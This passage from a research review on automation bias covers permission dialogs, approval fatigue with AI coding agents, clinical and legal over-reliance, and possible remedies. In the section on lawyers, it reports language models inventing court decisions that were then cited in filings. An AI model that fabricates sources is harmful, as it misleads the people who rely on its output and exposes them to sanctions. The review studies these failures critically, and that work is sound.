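Naming a function made people feel better informed and slightly more satisfied with their decision, but it did not significantly change how many agreed. The precision of the other estimates suggests that the true effect on agreement is between a fall of 1 percentage point and a rise of 6. Inattention is not a good explanation for such a small effect, because people were told twice to read carefully and their ratings show that they noticed the difference.

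The phrase "to work correctly" is close to a placebic justification, but it also implies that the app will fail without the permission. A person who wants the app has a reason to take that seriously. Every request in the experiment included a text, so the results can't show whether the vague reason worked better than no reason.

The other phrases show that content can matter. The promise about data raised agreement by about 8 points, although participants could not check it. The reference to a privacy policy did not explain why the app requested access, yet people felt better informed after reading it. As with the placebic explanations of recommendations, the effect on what people said was clearer than the effect on what they did.

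Real apps often give uninformative reasons for their permission requests. Elbitar and her co-authors classified 720 rationale sentences from popular apps and found that 30% named no function and another 12% named only a vague one. Of 428 screenshots, 17% named no function and 14% named only a vague one. The screenshots are a better guide to what users see, because a sentence that names no function may appear beside one that does.

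### An empty reason or none

Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, made the comparison that the 2025 experiment lacked. They asked 2,579 American Android users to imagine they had just installed a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, each of which requested their location. Some people were given no reason for the request. Others were given an informative reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or the uninformative sentence "Your location is needed for app functionality." The table shows how many allowed access to either their precise or approximate location.

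| App | No reason | Informative | Uninformative | Mentions advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 59.1% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| Local news | 84.5% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Ride-sharing | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

For all three apps, agreement was slightly lower with the uninformative reason than with no reason, but these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about −10 to +4 percentage points for the wallpaper app and about −9 to +1 for the news app, so both intervals exclude a gain of 8 points like the one Tan found. The ride-sharing app is a weaker test of whether reasons matter, because almost everyone agreed anyway.

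This is the most direct evidence on empty reasons for permission requests, and it counts against the idea that such reasons make people more likely to comply with a computer. It doesn't show that a reason's content never matters, partly because one of the "informative" reasons was nearly empty too. The wallpaper app's stated reason was that it would use the location to improve its service and provide "a better experience", without explaining how.

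Many participants may not have taken in the reasons. After the last request, only 32% could pick out which reason they had seen, if any, from six options, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. When Berke and Johnson reanalysed only the people who answered correctly, they again found that the reasons had no significant effect on whether people granted the ride-sharing app access. But so few people refused it access that the analysis was very unlikely to detect an effect.

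Several things could explain the difference from Tan's result. Each of Tan's participants saw one request with a text and one without, which could have made the missing reason more noticeable. Berke and Johnson tested only requests for location, and their dialog let people share an approximate location instead of refusing. People also had 12 more years to get used to permission requests before Berke and Johnson's study.

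### Reasons that make people less willing

An uninformative reason can also do harm. *Privacy Tipping Points in Smartphones Privacy Preferences* (Shih, Liccardi and Weitzner, 2015) surveyed 34 people on their own phones for four weeks. Participants answered questions throughout the day about whether they would disclose their location or activity, sometimes to a named app and sometimes for a stated purpose.

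People were most willing to share when the question gave neither an app nor a purpose, and less willing when it gave the vague purpose "so that the app has your information". That phrase only restates the request, so it is a purer placebic justification than "to work correctly". When the purpose was specific, people were more willing to share if it seemed to benefit the user, and least willing if only the developer would gain.

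Shih and colleagues suggest that a vague purpose makes people more aware of privacy. An empty reason might then draw attention to a request that people would otherwise have granted without much thought, which is the opposite of what the script theory predicts. But their participants often answered the same question for all seven purposes in turn, including that the app could "sell this information and make money". The vague purpose may have looked suspicious mainly because participants saw it alongside purposes like that one, a comparison that people who see a single request can't make.

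Other research also suggests that giving a reason can make people less likely to agree. Shih and colleagues cite a study by Knijnenburg and Kobsa in which people's willingness to give information to a recommendation service varied with the justification they received. *Analysing the Influence of Loss Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour* (2023) reports an experiment with 848 people on requests that emphasised either the benefits of agreeing or the losses from refusing. When the request was hard to understand, emphasising benefits made people less likely to agree, possibly because it made them suspicious. Emphasising losses made them more likely to agree.

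Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel found no such effect on decisions when they compared positive and negative phrasing. Their requests were all fairly easy to understand, so the results may be compatible. A user who can see why a scanner needs a camera has less reason to look for clues in the wording.

### Getting used to dialogs

People may also stop reading dialogs because they see so many of them. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warn that frequent requests in harmless situations may train users to approve everything, whatever the consequences. If requests are too rare, users may worry that the phone is revealing data without asking them.

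Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested people's responses to a consent dialog in a field experiment with about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers concluded that people were used to accepting software licences and accepted a dialog more readily the more it looked like a licence. The polite phrase "We would like" had a similar effect in the 2025 experiment. Elbitar and her co-authors suspect that polite wording makes a permission seem optional, which would mean that people had noticed the wording.

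Benton, Camp and Garg, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, found that permission requests on Android were ineffective even with an added text warning. How many times an app had been downloaded strongly affected whether participants installed it. Participants seem to have used popularity as a shortcut for judging apps, so ignoring the permissions doesn't mean that they gave the decision no thought.

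Habituation is hard to demonstrate from approval rates alone. A user who allows 20 requests in a row may have stopped reading them, or may have installed 20 apps that requested reasonable permissions. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to include a request that the user would refuse if they considered it.

### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

AI agents have made this problem more pressing. These programs carry out tasks in many steps and may ask for approval before some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

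Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The rise doesn't show that users became less careful, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the people who still received prompts may have differed from those in the earlier data.

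Even a 97% approval rate is not necessarily too high. If an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 990 of them, or 99%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 commands at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but on average approves 9.7 of the ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic therefore also reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent on code in an environment created for the study. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

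The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, but the testers who saw 50 prompts might have been those who clicked through fastest. Unless Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random and accounted for testers who never reached it, part of the fall could come from differences between testers.

Fifty harmless prompts are also some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so they lower p, the chance that something is wrong, in the formula for when to check. But they don't lower it enough to justify ignoring a dangerous command. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a run of 50 harmless ones would occur about 22% of the time.

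Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so habituation during the session can't be the main reason. They may have brought the habit from previous work. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs. A comparison group that examined the same commands without having to finish a task would show how many professionals could identify the danger.

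People who use Claude Code for their own work also set it up to show them fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Writing such a rule is a deliberate choice, unlike clicking "approve" without reading, though people may do it because they are tired of the prompts.

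Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The figures cover changes within a session and across the whole user base, but they don't follow individual users over months, which would be the best way to find out whether people approve more as they gain experience. The experiment also didn't vary the reason given for a command.

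### Habit, usefulness and trust

People may agree to a request from software out of habit, because they want what the software does, or because they trust it. Only trust is close to automation bias. The evidence from phones suggests that usefulness matters most. When Cao and colleagues asked people why they had allowed a request, the most common answers were that they wanted a feature that needed the permission (37%), that they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise (25%) and that they trusted the developer (23%).

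Their behaviour supports these answers. People denied 26.9% of the requests they had not expected when using the app, compared with 12.2% of those they had expected. Berke and Johnson's participants were far more willing to share their location with a ride-sharing app than with a wallpaper app. Of those who agreed, 90.7% gave the ride-sharing app their precise location, while 71.3% gave the news app only an approximate one. People who approved everything out of habit would not make these distinctions.

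Habit probably still plays some part. Few of Cao's participants said they had agreed just to make the dialog go away, but people may not notice when they act out of habit, and being asked for a reason prompts them to supply a sensible one. The wallpaper app is better evidence, because 57% of people let it use their location although it had no obvious need to. But the choice was imaginary, so some of them may not have cared.

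Trusting an app often means trusting the people behind it. Cao's participants could say that they trusted the developer, and the promise not to collect data worked in the 2025 experiment even though nobody could verify it. In the 2021 experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, 37% of participants wrongly thought that the app developer's rationale came from the phone's operating system. A weak reason might persuade more people if they believe it comes from Apple or Google. This is a guess, because the researchers did not report whether the participants who made this mistake agreed more often.

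Users approve 97% of AI agents' commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. If they approved commands because they generally trusted the agent's judgement, they would probably accept more of its plans. But a plan is also easier to assess, because it describes what the agent intends to do, and users may reject it just to ask for something different. A single command interrupts the work and may be hard to interpret, so approving it is the quickest way to get the result. Habit and the wish to finish could therefore explain most approvals of commands, even among people who don't think the agent is especially reliable.

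No experiment described here had a person make the same request, so the high approval rates aren't evidence that people defer more to machines than to other people. A user might give a taxi driver their location as readily as a ride-sharing app, and a programmer might approve a colleague's commands with little checking after the first 50.

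## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys

Unlike most laboratory volunteers, people who use a decision support system at work have trained for the job, know the system, and may harm somebody if they make a wrong decision. Studying them can show whether automation bias occurs outside the laboratory.

But these studies rarely have a control group, and investigators tend to choose cases because something went wrong. If 1,000 crews trust their satellite navigation without checking it and one runs aground, the accident report leaves out the 999 that arrived safely.

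### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. A software fault gave wrong risk scores to workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers could not ethically have given the workers wrong scores on purpose.

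In one county, workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault caused some database searches to return zero when they should have found records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Researchers later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown.

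The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the tool seems to have changed which ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, workers investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have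 chosen well.

This suggests that the workers did not simply defer to the tool. Among reports with the same displayed score, they overrode the tool more often when the score was wrong, even though this meant asking a supervisor. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, by contrast, most students obeyed false alerts despite having the correct information one click away. The difference may be partly because the hotline workers had done the job before the tool existed and their decisions affected real children. A bare number may also be easier to doubt than a specific warning about a named medicine.

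But the study doesn't show that the workers were free of automation bias. The researchers could not work out which earlier reports the fault would have mislabelled, so they had no baseline. If workers would have investigated 50% of the mislabelled reports without the tool, the false label added 7 percentage points. Workers also barely distinguished scores that were too high from scores that were right, except among the highest scores. They may have had a good reason, since overlooking a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit.

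It also doesn't show that workers recognised the errors. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct information, so they could have produced the same pattern by forming their own opinion and giving the score little weight. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The score therefore seems to have had little influence on these decisions. But it's unclear why the share then rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, unless its introduction led workers to consult the records more.

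De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records and experience of the job from before the tool both helped the workers. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Workers who had never done the job without the tool might have followed it more often.

### Electrocardiograms that doctors did not correct

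Most modern ECG machines print a diagnosis, which a doctor is supposed to confirm or correct. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-examined ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. This irregular heart rhythm raises the risk of a stroke, and doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, re-examined computer-labelled ECGs from Swedish primary care and included atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

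| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computer diagnoses re-examined | 2,298 | 988 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 442 (19%) | 89 (9%) |
| Patients whose doctor did not correct the error | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Patients who got unnecessary drugs | 39 | At least 12 |

In the study by Bogun and colleagues, 90 patients also had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the wrong reading. None of the Swedish patients who wrongly received anticoagulants had a major bleed.

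These figures show that doctors leave many computer errors uncorrected even when real patients are involved. They don't show how many of the doctors' errors the computer caused, because neither study had doctors read the same ECGs unaided. In Tsai's laboratory experiment, doctors made almost as many errors without the computer's wrong reading as with it. Many of the Swedish ECGs were also hard to read, since about half of the false diagnoses involved extra heartbeats that made the rhythm irregular. But a doctor working alone would have had to think of atrial fibrillation unprompted, so the computer probably contributed to some of the mistakes.

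Accepting the diagnosis was often a reasonable policy. According to Lindow and colleagues, the computer was right in 93% of the cases it labelled atrial fibrillation, and a family doctor might not have done as well. It was right in only 66% of the cases it labelled flutter. A flutter diagnosis was about five times as likely to be wrong, so the formula for when to check implies that checking it prevents about five times the loss, if the two mistakes are equally harmful. The study doesn't report whether doctors corrected flutter diagnoses more often. The error was found in all nine cases in which the doctor consulted a cardiologist. Expertise made the check easier, although the doctors who asked for help may already have had doubts.

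### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have cited these in court without looking them up. An early American case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a lawyer's ChatGPT output included ten fabricated cases. The legal scholar Charlotin maintains a database of decisions about such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which includes *Mata*. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a count from this database by the legal website Vaquill, lists 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

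Courts have begun to cite these counts. Vaquill reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that Charlotin had identified 239 American cases of AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings. In November 2025, Britain's Upper Tribunal dealt with a lawyer who had cited one invented case and misrepresented four others. Charlotin records that the case ended in a referral to the profession's regulator.

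Lawyers' failure to check whether the cases AI cites exist is clearer evidence of over-reliance than the ECG studies, because checking takes no rare skill and failing to do so can lead to a fine or suspension. Pfefferkorn writes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders and training on the ethical use of AI. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's experiment, money and feedback made people reject more wrong answers, but far from all of them.

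People still need to check the output of specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. At a rate of 17% per question, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

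Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the court figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The increase could reflect wider use of AI or more suspicious judges, even if lawyers check as carefully as before. The database also contains only errors that somebody caught.

Lawyers who accept AI citations may be applying a habit that works with people, rather than deferring to AI because it is a machine. They also sign documents that junior colleagues have drafted. Junior colleagues seldom invent cases, so a properly formatted citation is normally good evidence that the case is real. AI can invent a case and still format the citation properly.

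### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Accident investigators can reconstruct how people came to trust a faulty machine. The *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that Lee and See give as an example of over-trust, left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) attributes the grounding to the officers' over-reliance on automation, inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

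The design problems began 52 minutes into the voyage, when the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind or current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this change, according to an NTSB letter about the accident. The autopilot also did not compare the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board, according to another NTSB letter. Marine Link reports that the receiver's warning light was in a chart room that officers seldom visited at sea. The bridge displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned route.

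Over-trust explains why the officers did not discover the fault in other ways. They plotted their hourly positions from GPS alone and treated Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to Boston's shipping lanes. When an object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, he concluded it was the buoy, although he could not see it because of glare from the sun. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and several red ones, but the second officer took no action.

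Skitka attributed commission errors to people not looking at the other evidence. The second officer's reliance on GPS partly fits this, but the chief officer did look at the radar and misread it because of what the GPS had led him to expect. He also testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C twice that evening and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a GPS error that had been growing for more than a day.

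Heavy workload is not a convincing explanation, because the weather was good and the officers described most of the voyage as uneventful. No rule required them to believe the GPS either. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticises the investigators for emphasising automation over basic seamanship. It points out that the crew had left the depth alarm set to zero, so it could not warn them of shallow water.

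Unchecked trust in a colleague also played a part in this well-known case of over-reliance on automation. The ship's master asked the chief officer three times whether he had seen the buoy. When the chief officer finally said that the ship had passed it, the master asked whether he had detected it on radar, but not whether anyone had seen it.

Some accidents are poor evidence because writers disagree about what the machine showed. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Packin (2020), in *Consumer Finance and AI*, calls this a case of automation bias, saying that the crew trusted a computer that had recorded the plane as a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the computer correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Both sources rely on later commentary rather than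 the US Navy's own investigation.

### Robodebt and the power to disagree

People may also follow a machine because their organisation expects them to, even if they don't particularly trust it. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

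Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer example, from public administration. It began in 2015, and a royal commission reported on it in 2023. The scheme compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not supply more detailed evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system averages this to $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. It then calculates a debt they don't owe.

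The commission found that the scheme was unfair and illegal. Its designers had chosen the wrong calculation, which the system carried out as they intended. Officials had received legal advice against this use of averages before the scheme started. They also removed much of the checking that staff had done and left recipients to prove they owed nothing. Some staff recognised the problem and complained to their superiors but could not stop it.

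Over-trust by front-line staff therefore explains little of the failure. Heavy caseloads were part of the reason for automating, but hiring more staff would not have corrected the debts if the rules still required them to use the average. At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, workers could override even a "mandatory" label if a supervisor agreed. Robodebt also shows why compliance by the public is hard to interpret. Many recipients paid debts they did not owe, but the government demanding payment could take money from them, so they did not necessarily pay because they trusted its computer.

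### What people say about automated investment advice

Surveys can include far more people than a study of one workplace, and researchers can randomly vary the source of the advice. Packin asked 800 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, to imagine investing either 15% or 60% of their savings. Half read that the recommendations came from a "reputable stockbroker", and half that they came from a "reputable online automated investment advisor". People with the automated adviser were more confident that they had received the best recommendation, whichever share of their savings they imagined investing. They were also more willing to use the same service again after learning that the investment had lost 30%.

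This seems to contradict Dietvorst's finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But Dietvorst's participants could use their own forecasts instead, and a loss doesn't prove that investment advice was bad, since the whole market may have fallen. People may also distrust stockbrokers because brokers can earn commission on what they sell. A comparison with an independent human adviser might have given a different result.

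Packin concludes that trust in algorithms is leading to the "death of the second opinion". She did not ask whether people would seek a second opinion, so her results don't establish this. Her participants also had no money at stake, and in the experiments on explanations, stated trust predicted people's behavior poorly.

### Experience with AI and advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn measured decisions in a simulated task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then saw an identification from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

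The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate from a model that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more are also aware of AI's limits.

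The main problem is that the 25% includes people who switched from wrong to right, so the curve shows reliance rather than over-reliance. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the accuracy of their use of the advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top of the scale also represents few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. People chose their own exposure to AI, so those with more of it may differ in other ways, such as their education.

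Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the plane to check the advice. Cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from an AI, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

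The cadets' training may have helped, but they also took the survey three years later than the public and identified more of the practice aircraft correctly (77%, compared with 52%). The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that experience with AI protects people, although the analysis did not test for a nonlinear relationship.

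Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because they counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. The study had 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of its nine conditions, which should give about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right and kept their answer in those trials would have been counted as rejecting the advice, although they were not averse to the algorithm.

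Respondents in these surveys showed no general tendency to defer to a machine more than to a person. The comparison is possible because some respondents received the same advice from a human analyst. In the nine-country sample, people switched most often for a human when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Among the cadets and the younger members of the public, the difference between human and AI advice was about one percentage point or less and not statistically significant.

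The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not. Being well tested is a good reason to trust an adviser's identification, so this result doesn't show that an empty reason would persuade them.

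## Tested remedies and legal safeguards

Employers can try to reduce automation bias through training, incentives or software design, and lawmakers can require them to. The aim is for people to reject a machine's wrong advice while still accepting its correct advice. Many experiments measure only whether people reject wrong advice, but a remedy that makes people warier of a machine can do more harm than good if they also start rejecting correct advice.

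Suppose a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 5 points less likely to follow right advice. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and anyone who rejects right advice makes a mistake, the warning reduces errors when

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 5

The warning prevents more errors than it causes whenever the machine is wrong more than 20% of the time. With a machine that is wrong half the time, as in several of the experiments above, the warning prevents 10 errors per 100 cases and causes 2.5. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, it prevents one error per 100 cases and causes almost five. An experiment with an unreliable machine can therefore overstate how well a remedy would work with a real product.

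### Accountability and experience of failures

If people defer to a machine because they feel it shares the responsibility, they should defer less when they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with simulated flights. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the computer aid more and made fewer errors. This is better evidence for the responsibility theory than Skitka's earlier correlations, because the experimenters decided who was accountable. But people who are held accountable also have more to lose from a mistake, which is a reason to check advice from any source.

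Another approach is to let people see the machine fail before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

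Seeing a machine fail can also make people too suspicious. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might make errors restored their trust, but also made them rely on it more even when that was unwarranted. Training might avoid both problems if it taught people which cases a machine gets wrong, for example that a prescribing system is reliable on drug interactions but not on doses.

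### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring people to give their own answer first prevents them from using a machine's answer as a substitute. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this requirement and similar designs with 199 people, who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw an AI's suggestion, while others had to click to see it or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

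People who answer before seeing the computer's advice may defend their first answer even when it is wrong. The doctors in Goddard's study all answered first, and the advice corrected more of their answers than it made wrong, so they would have made more errors overall if they had all kept their first answers. Answering first also takes time, and for a difficult diagnosis it could use up most of the time the computer was meant to save.

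Having people make their own judgment before they see the computer's is a remedy with no obvious equivalent for requests. A doctor can diagnose a patient before seeing the computer's diagnosis, but a phone user can't decide whether to share their location with an app until the app has requested it.

### Warnings and responsibility in a hiring task

A warning costs much less than training or a new procedure. *Check the box!* tested two short instructions on 93 people, mostly students, who acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each one's suitability. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by opening an applicant's details.

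One group got a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the assessments was essential. A third group read instead that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average per person | Basic description | Warned of errors | Made responsible |
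|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Visits to detailed pages, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Visits to detailed pages, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to look at more details, although the difference was statistically significant only for the first job. Neither instruction significantly affected how many suitable applicants people chose, but those who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly. They weren't necessarily overconfident, because two of the four questions behind the rating were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments.

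There may have been little bias for the warning to reduce, because even the group without it averaged more than four correct choices. Someone who simply chose the dashboard's top five would have got at most three right if those five included the two overrated applicants. The researchers also excluded four people who finished both tasks unusually quickly and who may have been the most inclined to accept the dashboard's assessments without checking. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect on the first job runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 applicants.

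The finding on responsibility seems to conflict with Skitka's. The researchers suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so telling them they are responsible adds little. They also cite research in which people did better when held responsible for how they made a decision, but not when held responsible for how it turned out. That distinction doesn't fully explain the finding, because the responsible group did expect questions about their reasoning.

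*Check the box!* also describes a flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They made fewer commission errors, but not fewer omission errors, than either a control group or people who were only prompted to verify the output. Explaining how people come to over-rely on machines may therefore be more useful than telling them to check. Lyell's students, who were told to check, still usually obeyed false alerts.

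### Money and feedback with language models

Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on training and better evidence on incentives and feedback. In Qazi's study, all the doctors had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores, so such a course isn't enough on its own.

Shaw and Nave had more success combining money with immediate feedback, which made people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

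Jones and colleagues varied only the feedback that students received. Feedback protected them from a model with a bad record, but made them more likely to follow a model with a good record when it was wrong. The students learned how reliable the model generally was, which did not help them recognise an unusual mistake. Most users of a good product would face the same risk, since they would usually see it succeed.

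Financial incentives alone led participants in Marcoccia's study to consult the AI less, which helped only because that AI was nearly always wrong. With a better AI, they would have given fewer correct answers by consulting it less.

Feedback is also hard to provide for many important decisions. An employer can find out how well the people it hired are doing, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. If hiring software gives good applicants low scores, the staff who follow it may never find out.

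### A right to contest decisions

Rejected applicants could supply some of the missing feedback if they could challenge the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest significant decisions made by AI, such as those about loans or university places. They base the right on due process, the principle that people are entitled to fair procedures in important decisions about them.

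American proposals for regulating AI had mostly focused on whole systems, for example by requiring audits. Kaminski and Urban also want individuals to have a right to contest AI decisions. An audit might find that a lending system is right about 98% of applicants, but this doesn't help someone the system has confused with another person of the same name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and a 2018 Brazilian law lets people request a review.

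Automation bias is one difficulty a right to contest machine decisions would face. According to Kaminski and Urban, people may be overconfident in these decisions and therefore biased against challenges to them. Someone who hears an appeal may assume that the computer was right and demand unusually strong evidence that it was wrong.

This legal argument draws on psychology but adds no new behavioural data. It is plausible, but reviewers may be just as reluctant to overturn a colleague's decision. A researcher could test this by giving reviewers identical appeals and telling some that a computer made the original decision and others that a person did. The argument is also about whether people accept decisions a machine has already made, so it isn't evidence about whether they grant a machine's requests.

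Empty reasons weaken the right to contest a decision, because people need to know why it went against them to challenge it effectively. A letter that reads "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" is close to a placebic justification and gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute.

To work out what the right should look like, Kaminski and Urban compare four existing systems for challenging decisions or claims. They classify such systems by whether they use precise rules or general standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or also establish substantive rights (those concerning the outcome a person is entitled to). The table shows roughly how the systems differ.

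| System | What people can challenge | Rules or standards | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to contest | Certain automated decisions | General standard | A chance to challenge the decision |
| US notice-and-takedown law | Claims that online material infringes copyright | Precise rules | Set steps for removing and restoring material |
| US Fair Credit Billing Act | Charges on a credit card bill | Precise rules | Correction of specified billing errors |
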